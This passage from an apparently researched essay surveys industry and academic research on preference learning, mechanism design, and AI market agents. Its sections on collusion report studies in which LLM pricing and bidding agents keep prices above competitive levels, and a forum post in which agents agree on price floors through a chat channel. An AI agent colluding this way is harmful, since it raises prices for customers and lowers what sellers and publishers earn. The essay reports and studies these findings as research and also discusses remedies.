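Microsoft researchers then adapted the idea for larger-scale training of language models in *Direct Nash Optimization* (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, 2024). The method starts from the fact that, in the SPO update, the gap between any two answers' rewards equals η times the difference between the changes in their log probabilities. One can therefore train the model on pairs of answers until its own probabilities predict the reward gaps, without a separate reward model.

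Computing the exact rewards would take far too many comparisons, so Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) has a practical version:

1. The model being trained writes five answers to each prompt, and OpenAI's stronger GPT-4-Turbo writes a sixth.
2. GPT-4-Turbo reads all six side by side and scores them on a six-point scale.
3. The researchers keep pairs in which the better answer scores at least 5 and the worse one at least two points less. One point is enough if the better answer came from the model in training.
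4. They train the model to make the better answer in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. The next round uses new prompts and the updated model.

The starting model, Orca-2.5, had seven billion parameters. Rosset and colleagues tested it on the 805 prompts of AlpacaEval 2.0. For each prompt, GPT-4-Turbo judges whether the model's answer is better than GPT-4-Turbo's own. The benchmark also reports a win rate corrected for length, because judges tend to favour longer answers.

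| Training | Win rate | Win rate corrected for length |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| GPT-4-Turbo's answer always counts as better | 16.1% | 16.2% |
| Fixed set of comparisons | 18.2% | 19.5% |
| DNO, using only pairs that GPT-4-Turbo's answer wins | 19.2% | 21.6% |
| DNO, three rounds | 25.0% | 22.6% |
| DNO, six rounds and ten times as many prompts | 34.4% | 33.1% |

The abstract gives the improvement as from 7 to 33 percent, but only the second figure is corrected. With both corrected, the gain is about 22 percentage points, not 26. The model's accuracy on school mathematics problems fell from 63.5 to 54.2 percent after three rounds, although its average over six reasoning tests rose slightly.

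These results show that a model can improve by learning from comparisons of its own recent answers, but they provide little evidence about how the method handles cyclic preferences. The practical version gives each of the six answers a single score, so the training pairs cannot contain a cycle among them in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The preferences also came from GPT-4-Turbo rather than from groups of people who disagree, so the results don't show that the model found a fair compromise between raters.

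A later replication supports that narrower conclusion. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the practical version at Synopsys, a chip-design software company, using models from 2024. Over three rounds, the corrected win rate against GPT-4o rose from 31.7 to 45.3 percent for an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and from 6.8 to 18.4 percent for a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. But GPT-4o wrote the sixth answer, scored the training answers, served as the opponent and judged the final test, so part of the gain may come from learning to write like GPT-4o. When a larger Llama model scored the training answers instead, the smaller Llama model gained 8.4 points instead of 13.6. Tsai and colleagues ran each setup only once and did not test cyclic preferences.

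Several newer methods also look for an equilibrium. One of them, INPO, reached 42.6 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0 without a proprietary model in the training process, according to Tsai and colleagues. They also cite SimPO, which assumes a single score for each answer and reached 44.7 percent. The two methods started from different versions of Llama, so their results aren't directly comparable, but SimPO's result shows that a high score on this benchmark doesn't require a preference game. The benchmark is a weak guide, since other researchers reached 86.5 percent with a program that gives the same specially crafted reply to every prompt. The theoretical case for preference games is stronger. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Liu and colleagues that cycles arise with high probability under one standard type of preference model.

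### Raters with something to gain

The players in these preference games are models, and the raters are trusted to report their preferences honestly. But a rater who cares how the trained model behaves may have reason to lie. Assigning dollar values to the answers for each of the three groups shows why.

| Group | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $10 | $9 | $0 |
| 2 | $0 | $10 | $5 |
| 3 | $5 | $0 | $10 |
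| Total | $15 | $19 | $15 |

These values match the earlier rankings, so honest comparisons lead to the equal mix, which is worth $6.33 on average to group 1. If group 1 falsely claims to prefer B to A, B beats each of the other answers with a two-thirds majority. The equilibrium is then always to answer B, which is worth $9 to group 1, so group 1 gains by lying. The lie also raises total welfare from $16.33 to $19, because rankings don't show that group 1 likes B almost as much as A. With other values, a lie could reduce welfare.

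A truthful mechanism has to rule out such gains. Novikov (2026), in *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory*, gives the condition in its usual form:

*u*(*F*(true report, others' reports)) ≥ *u*(*F*(any other report, others' reports)),

where *F* is the rule that turns reports into an outcome and *u* is the value of that outcome to the person reporting. The condition must hold for every person and whatever the others report. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved how demanding it is. If there are at least three possible outcomes, people may rank them in any way, and the rule picks a single outcome without using payments or chance, then only a dictatorship is truthful.

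One solution is to ask a narrower question. Suppose three raters are asked how cautious a model should be on a scale from 0 to 10, and they want 2, 3 and 10. If the developer uses the average, 5, the second rater can report 0 and lower the result to 4, closer to what she wants. If the developer uses the median, 3, no rater can gain by exaggerating. But the median ignores how far away the third rater is. If each rater's loss is the squared distance from what they want, the total loss is 50 at the median and 38 at the average.

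Payments can also make honest reporting best for everyone. The VCG mechanism charges each group for the harm its report causes the others. In the example above, it would choose B. Without group 1, the best answer would be C, worth $15 to the other two groups, who get only $10 from B, so group 1 pays $5. By the same calculation, group 2 pays $6 and group 3 pays nothing. However, the developer has to collect dollar values instead of quick comparisons, and people who normally earn money for rating answers would have to pay. The developer could compensate them with a fixed fee that doesn't depend on their reports.

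How much this matters depends on who the raters are. A contractor paid by the task probably has little reason to care which answer wins, and is more likely to be careless than strategic. A hotel chain or political campaign that can submit feedback has much more to gain.

### When raters also know something

Raters may prefer an answer because they like it or because they know it is correct. In *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, Bergemann, Bojko and colleagues (2024) study participants who have both private preferences and private information about a fact that affects everyone. They prove that a mechanism relying only on participants' reports cannot always maximise welfare, even in some favourable cases, if telling the truth must remain each participant's best choice after they learn what the others know. They solve this by letting payments depend on data that arrive after the decision.

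For example, a chatbot is deciding whether to recommend a hotel to a reader who wants to swim. The recommendation is worth $2 to the hotel. It is worth $6 to the reader if the pool is open, and costs her $6 if it is closed. The hotel's owner knows the pool is closed. If the platform calculates the harm from the owner's report, he can claim the pool is open, pay nothing and gain $2. If the platform waits for the reader's complaint before setting the payment, it charges him $6. Lying would cost him $4 overall, so he does better to tell the truth.

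The mechanism works exactly if the later data reveal the fact completely, or if the data are right on average and everyone's value changes in proportion to the quantity being estimated. Otherwise it works approximately, and more accurately with better data. Bergemann and colleagues apply it to text from a language model. The platform starts from the answer it would ordinarily give, which is meant to reflect users' preferences, and charges participants more the further they push the text away from that answer.

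Their participants are advertisers and content providers, not the raters used in RLHF. The idea could apply to raters where developers can later check their judgments against evidence. For instance, a developer can run code that a rater approved, but can't test whether a rater was honest about preferring a friendly tone. The researchers also suggest using clicks and follow-up questions as data, but these only partly reflect readers' interests.

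### Whose preferences count

The economics groups wrote only some of this work. *Data-Driven Mechanism Design*, which appeared at EC in 2025, has six authors. Four list Google Research as an affiliation, and the other two were at Yale. All four had worked on the token auction, which weights advertisers' models by their bids. The Google Research page for one of the four, Renato Paes Leme, describes an interest in problems between economics and computation and lists no papers about training models on preferences.

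Machine-learning researchers appear to have developed the training methods. The SPO paper had five authors, three of them at Google Research, and Swamy did most of his work there as a student researcher from Carnegie Mellon University. They published at a machine-learning conference and tested their method on robots. The DNO paper's six authors were all at Microsoft Research, but none is among the nine permanent researchers on the economics group's September 2026 list. One of them, Arindam Mitra, had led earlier work on the Orca models. The DNO paper doesn't name its authors' teams, so their description here as machine-learning researchers is an inference from their other work.

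The two fields did share ideas. Swamy and colleagues built on a 2015 study of learning from comparisons by Miroslav Dudík, Alex Slivkins and others, which used the same equilibrium under the name "von Neumann winner". Slivkins is now in Microsoft's economics group.

University researchers asked most directly whose preferences should count. In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024), Vincent Conitzer of Carnegie Mellon and colleagues, mostly at universities, treated who should give feedback as a separate question from how to combine it. They also argued that adding near-copies of an answer should not change the result, which rules out what happened to A in the first example.

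The company papers mostly start with an existing set of preferences and don't address whose preferences should count. Swamy and colleagues come closest to that question, because they want to avoid leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy, but they take the population of raters as given. DNO uses GPT-4-Turbo's preferences. Bergemann and colleagues count whoever takes part in the mechanism, and represent users through the platform's ordinary answer.

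The choice of raters can matter more than the choice of training method. Suppose the three groups are equally common among users, but 60 percent of the raters come from group 1 and 20 percent from each of the other two. A now beats B with 80 percent of the raters and C with 60 percent, so the equilibrium is always to answer A. Two thirds of the users would prefer C to A, but the developer could not tell this from the raters' comparisons.

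## Collusion between learning agents

If two competing shops each tell a program to earn as much as it can, both programs may end up charging high prices without being told to cooperate. A price is supracompetitive if it is above what competing sellers would charge in a one-period equilibrium. "Algorithmic collusion" can mean several things, according to a 2025 article for the American Antitrust Institute, which uses "autonomous algorithmic collusion" for cases where programs learn to avoid competition without explicit instructions.

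### Why high prices can last

Many of the experiments use the same simple market. Two sellers offer similar products that cost $1 each to make, and both set a price in every period. If they charge *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the first seller's sales are

100 × *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> ÷ (*e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)</sup> + *e*<sup>4(2 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)</sup> + 1).

The 1 at the end stands for customers who buy nothing. The formula gives these profits per period:

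| Prices | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $1.47 (competitive) | $22.29 | $22.29 |
| Both charge $1.92 (monopoly) | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| Seller 1 cuts to $1.66, seller 2 stays at $1.92 | about $41 | about $20 |

Seller 1 earns about $7 more by cutting its price from $1.92, so two sellers who met only once would end up at $1.47. Sellers who meet again also have to consider how the other will respond. If seller 2 responds by charging $1.47 for one period and seller 1 matches it, seller 1 earns about $63 over the two periods, compared with $67.50 if it had left its price alone. The sellers don't need to communicate for this threat to work, as long as each can see the other's prices and cares about later profits.

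Researchers measure the result with a profit index:

(observed profit − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit).

An average profit of $27.19, for example, gives (27.19 − 22.29) ÷ (33.75 − 22.29) = 4.90 ÷ 11.46 = 0.43, which means the sellers have captured 43 percent of what they could gain by acting as one monopolist. A weakness of the index, which Lee (2026) points out in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, is that it also falls when sellers charge so much more than a monopolist would that customers leave.

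### Programs that learn by trial and error

In 2020 Emilio Calvano and three co-authors showed that programs can reach such prices without anyone programming a threat. Their sellers used Q-learning. A Q-learning program keeps a table that estimates, for each recent pair of prices, how much profit each possible next price will bring in the long run. After every period it updates the estimate for the price it has just charged:

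new estimate = (1 − *a*) × old estimate + *a* × (profit now + *d* × best estimate for the next period).

Here *a* sets how fast the program learns and *d* sets how much future profit counts. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. If a price cut earns $41 and a price war follows, the war's low profits gradually reduce the estimate for cutting.

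Calvano and his co-authors found that the programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. When one seller cut its price, the other cut too, and both then raised their prices back up over several periods.

One objection is that learning to collude takes too long. In simulations from *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026), simple learners that saw only their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to settle. A shop that changed its price every hour would take more than 11 years to get through 100,000 periods, and a competitor who understood the program could exploit it in the meantime.

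Another objection is that high prices may be an accident of how the programs learn. Lee cites several studies in which prices looked collusive because the programs had explored too little. Bichler and colleagues studied a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Two copies of UCB, a standard learning program, kept prices near the ceiling, although neither took the other's prices as input. Most other learning programs in the same market ended up competing.

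Some evidence comes from real markets. Lee cites a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins in local two-firm markets rose after both firms adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. This pattern fits collusion, although it does not show how the software chose its prices.

### GPT-4 as a pricing manager

A language model can set prices without first being trained in the market. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) ran two GPT-4 agents in the market described above for 300 periods at a time. In each period, each agent received both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with notes it had written to itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its competitor was a program. The two agents could communicate only through their prices.

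Fish and Gonczarowski are at Harvard, and Shorrer is at Penn State. Gonczarowski was a postdoc at Microsoft Research New England before he joined Harvard, where Fish was his PhD student. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic supported the research, in part through programs that give academics model access or cloud credits.

Fish and colleagues instructed every agent to maximize long-run profit, then added one of two endings to the instructions. In the "profit" prompt, they told the agent to avoid "actions which undermine profitability". In the "undercutting" prompt, they noted that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. They didn't mention cooperation or retaliation in either prompt. They ran the market 21 times with each prompt and measured the last 50 periods.

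Both prompts led to supracompetitive prices. The profit prompt led to significantly higher ones, sometimes above the monopoly price, and to profits close to a monopolist's. Fish and colleagues later tried a variation of the undercutting prompt and a newer model:

| Agents | Average price | Average profit | Profit index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt | $1.69 | $28.62 | 55% |
| GPT-4, undercutting prompt, told to prefer earlier profits | $1.69 | $28.25 | 52% |
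| GPT-5.2, profit prompt | $1.79 | $27.19 | 43% |

Telling GPT-4 to prefer earlier profits made almost no difference, although an economist would expect sellers who care less about the future to compete harder. When the researchers tested GPT-5.2 in February 2026, it still charged well above the competitive price. It earned less than GPT-4 had with the same prompt, so it seems to have colluded less successfully.

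To find out why prices stayed high, Fish and colleagues reset finished simulations to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by about 4 cents on average. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by about the same amount. Because the researchers changed the notes directly, this is good evidence that the notes affect prices.

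The evidence that agents punish each other is weaker. With the profit prompt, a 10-cent cut by one seller went with a cut of about 1 cent by the other in the next period. With the undercutting prompt, the response was a fifth of a cent. Responses this small would not deter a seller from cutting its price. In the example above, a seller that cuts to $1.66 and provokes a 3-cent cut still earns about $40, well over the $33.75 it earned before. The agents may be avoiding price wars that were unlikely to happen, although the average response to ordinary price changes may understate the response to a large cut.

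An agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than a competitor with the profit prompt. A merchant whose competitor used the profit prompt would therefore have a reason to choose the undercutting prompt.

A merchant might also ask the model whether it will collude. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it answered that it would not help and that price-fixing is illegal in many places. Several merchants could each get this answer, use the model in good faith and still charge prices above the competitive level.

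### Bidding agents that keep prices down

Buyers can also collude in auctions. In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. Fish and colleagues had two GPT-4 agents bid repeatedly for an item worth the same amount to both, say $10. Competition should push both bids up to $10 and leave the bidders with no profit. If they colluded perfectly, both would bid almost nothing and gain $5 each on average.

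Agents whose prompt mentioned that lower bids mean lower payments earned an average of $1.15 each, or 23 percent of the collusive maximum. The seller therefore received about $7.70 per item. Agents whose prompt mentioned that higher bids win more often earned only 6 cents each. The wording clearly mattered, though the exact figures are uncertain because there were 12 runs with each prompt.

After each auction in the experiment, the agents learned the lowest bid that would have won. Fish and colleagues note that Google introduced the same kind of feedback when it moved to first-price auctions for ads.

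### Newer models and mixed markets

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the pricing experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, and 76 percent of its runs ended above the competitive price. But with the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive level. Supracompetitive pricing under both prompts therefore does not occur with every language model.

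Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt only partly lowered prices. Deducting expected legal damages from the sellers' profits brought prices close to the competitive level, and adding a third seller that set prices at random lowered them even further.

In real markets, competing sellers may have different software, data or goals. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such differences with agents based on DeepSeek-R1:

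| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| Two patient agents, one with less data on past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents of different model sizes | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Most of the differences between the agents weakened collusion, but a difference in model size did not, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed it.

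Lee's results make it harder to count on a variety of models or a larger number of sellers to prevent collusion. He tested markets with four sellers, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies. Four copies of Anthropic's Claude captured 79 percent of the possible gain, and four copies of Google's Gemini captured 72 percent. DeepSeek's model captured 24 percent and OpenAI's GPT none, though GPT's prices had drifted above the monopoly level instead of falling to the competitive one. Mixing the models did not reliably reduce collusion. Markets that included Gemini, which opened at the highest price, were more collusive than the corresponding single-model markets. Gemini gained less from this than Claude or DeepSeek, which charged a few cents less and took some of its customers.

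Prices also depend on how a seller connects a model to the market. Bichler and colleagues found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw every past price and chose a new one each period. Agents that worked from summaries of past results and revised their pricing only once every 25 periods moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who examined only the model and its prompt would miss this effect.

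*Institutional AI* (2026) describes earlier work in which firms run by language models, each selling two products, divided the market between them without communicating. It also cites a 2026 study by Affonso of "vertical" collusion, in which a platform and its sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in shopping agents. A platform and its sellers could exploit a bias like the first-proposal bias in Microsoft's simulated market.

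Agents that can talk to each other may collude openly. *emergent price fixing by llm auction agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that models from every major developer used an optional chat channel to agree on minimum prices. In one message, an agent proposed that all sellers ask for 63 in the next round, with "no undercutting". The agents were told to maximize profit but were not told to collude. The post has not been peer reviewed, but the result is relevant to markets built on messaging protocols such as A2A.

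### Exploiting a no-regret learner

The companies' researchers published more on the related question of what happens when a strategic player faces a program that learns. Over many rounds, a no-regret learner does about as well on average as if it had repeated the best single action every time. Microsoft's study of Bing advertisers, described earlier, assumed something similar about the advertisers.

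The no-regret guarantee is quite weak. Suppose a program can either bid for an item worth $10 to its principal or stay out, and it picks whichever option has earned more in total so far. The seller gives it the first 100 items free, so bidding has earned $1,000. The seller then charges $20 per item. The program loses $10 each time but keeps bidding, because its total from bidding stays positive until it has bought another 100 items. It has now paid $2,000 for 200 items worth $2,000. Staying out would also have earned nothing, so the program has no regret, even though the seller has taken the entire gain.

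With a fixed and known value, the seller could simply have charged $10. In *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (2018), Braverman, Mao, Schneider and Weinberg proved that a seller can take almost all of the value from a large class of no-regret learners, even when the value changes from sale to sale and only the buyer can see it. They also described a learning program that protects the buyer. Against it, the seller can do no better than set an ordinary reserve price. Mao and Schneider later worked at Google.

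In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners* (2019), Yuan Deng, then at Duke University, and Schneider and Balasubramanian Sivan of Google Research extended the idea to games in general. Under mild assumptions, a player facing a no-regret learner can earn at least as much as it would by committing to a strategy first and having the learner play its best response. In the pricing example, a seller could commit to keeping its price at $1.64. The learner's best response is about $1.55. The committed seller then earns nearly $24 per period and the learner more than $29, compared with about $22 each under competition. Buyers pay more than they would under competition, even though neither seller has threatened the other.

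Some learners have a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret. Such a learner could not have done better by replacing every use of one action with another, so the trick with the free items fails. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that a strategic player cannot earn more against such a learner than it could by committing to a strategy first. Bichler and colleagues cite a related result for the market where the cheapest seller takes every sale. Two learners with this guarantee must end up close to the competitive price, while ordinary no-regret learners can keep prices high.

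Research on language models and autobidders also came close to the topic of collusion. *Strategic AI in Cournot Markets* (2026) cites *LLMs at the bargaining table*, a 2024 workshop paper whose authors include Deng, Mirrokni, Paes Leme and Zuo. That workshop paper studies bargaining, where the two sides have opposed interests over the price. At Microsoft, Lucier and Slivkins worked with two university researchers on autobidders that learn while respecting a budget and a target return. They proved in 2023 that a group of such autobidders achieves at least half the best possible value, after taking budgets into account. The guarantee limits how badly the market can allocate ads, but not how low the autobidders can push prices.

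### What the law covers

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. A seller that watches a competitor's prices and decides on its own not to undercut them does not break this law. Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement, but it too lets each firm adapt to its competitors. In October 2026, Lee still described an agreement as a general requirement of antitrust law. Two merchants whose agents behaved like those of Fish and colleagues, with no contact between them, would therefore probably not break either law.

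Competitors face greater legal risk when they use the same software and it pools their private data. The US Justice Department sued RealPage in 2024 over software that pooled competing landlords' private data to recommend rents. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, RealPage would stop using competitors' current private data to set rents. Keppo and colleagues think their finding on unequal data supports the theory behind the case. Sharing software is not illegal by itself. In August 2025 a federal appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that had separately licensed the same pricing program, in a case that did not depend on any exchange of confidential information.

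Some states have gone further. Since January 2026, California has specifically banned using a common pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and has made such cases easier to bring. New York has restricted software that coordinates rents among landlords.

US and EU officials do not excuse a firm because a program chose its price. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the Justice Department, who said in a May 2026 speech that "'The model did it' is not compliance." Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines, a firm is likewise responsible for the pricing software it uses. In *Eturas* (2016), a booking system shared by travel agencies had announced a cap on discounts. The EU's highest court ruled that courts may presume an agency colluded if it knew of the message and did not object.

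### When one company runs the auction and the bidding

Suppose two advertisers use Google's autobidding software in Google's auctions. Each values an ad space at $10, and the software holds their bids down to $7.70, the average in the experiment by Fish and colleagues. On an exchange with a 20 percent fee, the publisher loses $1.84 and the exchange loses 46 cents. The publisher could argue that competing buyers had coordinated through a common agent. If the software bid too high instead, advertisers would lose money and the exchange would earn more in fees. Either way, Google would hold private data about every advertiser's budget and target, and a court might ask whether it had used one customer's data to set another's bid.

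These examples are hypothetical, but European regulators have already objected to Google's position on both sides of the market. In September 2025 the European Commission fined Google €2.95 billion for favouring its own ad exchange. The Commission argued, in part, that Google's buying tools had steered advertisers' bids towards that exchange. It relied on the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position, which applies even without an agreement between companies. Google said it would appeal.

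Papers on bidding programs carry the same legal risk for such a company as papers on auction settings. Fish and colleagues cite a law firm that advises businesses not to disclose anything about their pricing algorithms, because regulators could treat the disclosure as a signal to competitors. This doesn't show that either company blocked a paper on collusion. University researchers could also study the subject without a company's help, since a short formula can simulate the market and anyone can pay to use the models. Garra's full set of experiments cost about $100.

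## Whether business interests explain the choice of questions

Economists at Microsoft and Google have written more about how to exploit programs that learn than about programs that collude. Fear of antitrust cases might explain this, but the companies' theorists had studied learning programs for years before language models could set prices. There are at least four possible explanations for choices like this one.

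| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Product need: the answer would improve something the employer sells | Topics follow the employer's products | Researchers without such a product ask the same question at the same time |
| Caution: the answer could hurt the employer in court or in the press | Gaps around awkward topics, and few embarrassing results | The employer publishes embarrassing results |
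| Skills: researchers use the tools they already have | New papers resemble their authors' old ones | Researchers take up topics that their tools don't suit |
| Academic fashion: colleagues, conferences and journals reward a topic | Many groups start within months of each other | One group works on the topic alone for years |

Researchers' skills and the company's product needs are hard to separate as explanations, because companies choose whom to hire. Suppose a field has ten economists, five who study ad auctions and five who study how platforms treat their customers. A company hires four auction specialists and one of the others, and all five continue their earlier work. Auctions then make up 80 percent of the company's research but half of the field's, even though no manager has assigned a topic.

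### Text auctions

The strongest evidence that product needs shaped the choice of questions is Google's work on auctions over text. Google depends on advertising, and Dütting and colleagues published the token auction in October 2023, less than a year after ChatGPT appeared. But in November, Feizi and colleagues at the University of Maryland asked how "LLM providers" could "make revenue" from ads, although a university doesn't sell chatbot ads. They pointed out that people had begun to use chatbots in place of search engines. They also criticized the token auction, but it had come out only a month earlier, so they had probably started their own work before reading it.

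Google's business may have had more influence on the auctions' objectives. None of Google's three designs includes the user's benefit as a separate part of its objective. *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, by contrast, assumes that advertisers' preferences generally conflict with the user's, and includes user satisfaction among the platform's aims. This contrast is only suggestive, because Feizi and colleagues valued satisfied users mainly as a source of revenue.

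The researchers' skills could also explain the choice of questions, since several designers of the token auction had worked on linked auctions. Microsoft was testing ads in Bing's AI search in 2023, so it had a similar need to Google's, but its ad business was much smaller. Its economists turned instead to shopping agents, a subject closer to its cloud business.

Dütting and colleagues did publish awkward results, including cases where the model invented discounts and a hotel. These reflect badly on the model but do little harm to Google's business. Publishing a finding that readers cannot tell paid wording from independent advice would be a harder test of Google's openness.

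### Agent markets

Within a year of Microsoft's May 2025 essay, at least four other teams published work on markets run by AI agents. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested bargaining in June, eleven months before Microsoft released its own bargaining benchmark. Five of the paper's six authors were at universities and one was at Google DeepMind.

The seller's agent received a product's retail price and estimated wholesale cost, and the buyer's agent received the retail price and a budget. Nine models played both roles against one another over 50 real products, with five budgets for each product. The choice of seller affected the discount more than the choice of buyer did. When GPT-3.5 was the seller, the average discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, compared with 14.9 points between sellers when GPT-3.5 was the buyer.

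Some buyers exceeded their budgets, and some sellers accepted less than the wholesale cost. Buyers with large budgets also conceded sooner, although they were instructed to get the lowest possible price. A year later, Microsoft found that buyers' agents paid close to their limits. A mostly academic team without Microsoft's commercial reasons had therefore asked nearly the same question and found a similar weakness.

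*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) also came before Microsoft's marketplace. It presents a mock online shop that researchers can reprogram to see how a shopping agent's choices change. As evidence that the subject matters, it cites OpenAI's launch of purchases inside ChatGPT and a Salesforce report in which 75 percent of retailers said AI agents would be essential by 2026. One company's product can evidently give researchers elsewhere a topic, which makes it harder to tell whether researchers chose a question because their employer's products needed it or because it was fashionable.

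*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, helps to separate the influence of product needs on the choice of questions from that of researchers' skills, because Google DeepMind and the Market Algorithms team have the same parent company. The paper covers a whole economy of agents rather than a single auction. It classifies such economies by whether people design them deliberately and by how easily trouble can spread from them to the human economy. Tomašev and colleagues expect that, without intervention, the agent economy will be unplanned and have few barriers between it and the human economy.

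They worry about a sudden collapse like the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which they link to automated trading. They also worry that people with better agents will keep getting better deals, citing the experiments by Zhu and colleagues. They suggest a separate currency for agents as a partial barrier. For example, if two assistants are trying to book the same holiday accommodation, the one that gives way could receive some of this currency and spend it on a request that matters more to its user.

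Tomašev and colleagues ran no experiments, so their paper is evidence of what DeepMind's researchers thought worth asking, not of how agents behave. Market Algorithms researchers worked on selling space and influence in generated text. The two groups share a parent company, so that does not explain the difference, but their different training and responsibilities might. Business interests could still have played some part, because Google wants developers to adopt its A2A standard, and Tomašev and colleagues treat A2A and similar standards as a sign that an agent economy is inevitable.

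### Anthropic's Project Deal

Anthropic tested an agent market with real people and goods. Its business interest is in selling models, and Bichler and colleagues cite a blueprint it published for building shopping and merchant agents with Claude.

In December 2025, according to Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to buy and sell. Each employee had a $100 budget and an agent based on Claude. The agents posted listings and haggled in the company's chat system without consulting their owners. Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel:

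- In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. One of these was the "real" run, after which people exchanged the goods. It produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.
- In the other two runs, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model, instead. These runs provide the main comparison between models.

In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. Across all four runs, 161 items sold at least twice. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was the seller and $38 when Haiku was.

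Participants hardly noticed a difference between the two models. They rated the fairness of the models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. If all 28 had chosen by tossing a coin, 17 or more would have favoured Opus about one time in six.

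The finding that Opus gets better prices suits a company that wants customers to pay for its strongest model. The survey finding that people didn't notice the difference suits it less, because it gives them less reason to pay for that model. Anthropic published both, and warned that people with weaker agents might not realize they were losing out. The better prices are a transfer, because if Opus gets a seller $2.68 more, the buyer pays $2.68 more. That part of the advantage would largely disappear if everyone used Opus, though the extra deals could increase total welfare.

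The participants were volunteers trading with colleagues, so the price differences might not hold among strangers or businesses. Anthropic's researchers gave an academic reason for the project. Economists had begun to theorize about agents that trade for people, but experiments had tended to use imaginary goods. The budgets totaled only $6,900, so a university could probably have run a similar market.

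### Awkward results and academic careers

Microsoft has published reports of agents that shopped and bargained badly, which is good evidence that it does not simply avoid questions that could hurt its business. But a company that sells software for agents also gains from finding faults it can fix. Assistants whose operators take payment to steer customers would be a more awkward subject. Microsoft's economists discussed paid placement in their essay but left it out of the simulator. They may have been cautious, or they may have followed the usual practice of starting with a simple case.

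Microsoft's postdocs, at least, have good reason to choose topics that interest academics and not only Microsoft, because most go on to university jobs. Microsoft Research lists the first jobs of 47 former postdocs who joined its economics group between 2009 and 2024. Forty-four went to universities, two stayed at Microsoft Research and one went to the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago.

### Preference learning and collusion

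Work on preference learning does little to show whether product need or fashion better explains the choice of questions. Any company that trains a chatbot on human ratings has to combine those ratings, so we would expect wide interest under either explanation. Several of the main papers appeared close together in 2023 and 2024, and their dates do not show who had the ideas first.

If researchers chose questions to suit their skills, we would expect the division of labour described earlier between machine-learning researchers and auction theorists, but that division was not strict. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, a 2025 conference paper listed by Microsoft Research, has six authors, none of whom is on the economics group's staff list.

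Company researchers mostly left the question of whose preferences count to universities. Caution could explain this, because any answer would displease someone. But so could their expertise, since machine-learning researchers know how to train a model on a given set of comparisons but aren't trained to decide who should supply them.

University researchers also led the work on collusion. Garra notes that Fish and colleagues claim to have run the first experiments on whether pricing agents based on language models collude by themselves. They thank the organizers of a 2023 National Bureau of Economic Research meeting on market design "for creating an environment that inspired this research". Few papers give such direct evidence of academic influence. AI companies also supported the study, although its results could embarrass any company that sells pricing agents.

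Gonczarowski's move from Microsoft to Harvard is weak evidence of caution at Microsoft, because he started his postdoc at Microsoft in 2019 and GPT-4 did not appear until 2023.

Google has a business reason to study collusion between bidders, which lowers what its auctions earn, but it also has a reason for caution, because a published paper might help a plaintiff. Banchio and Skrzypacz, in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), found that bidding programs are less likely to collude if they can learn from bids they could have made as well as from those they did make. They cite Google's auction design as support, because the feedback Google gives bidders lets their software learn this way.

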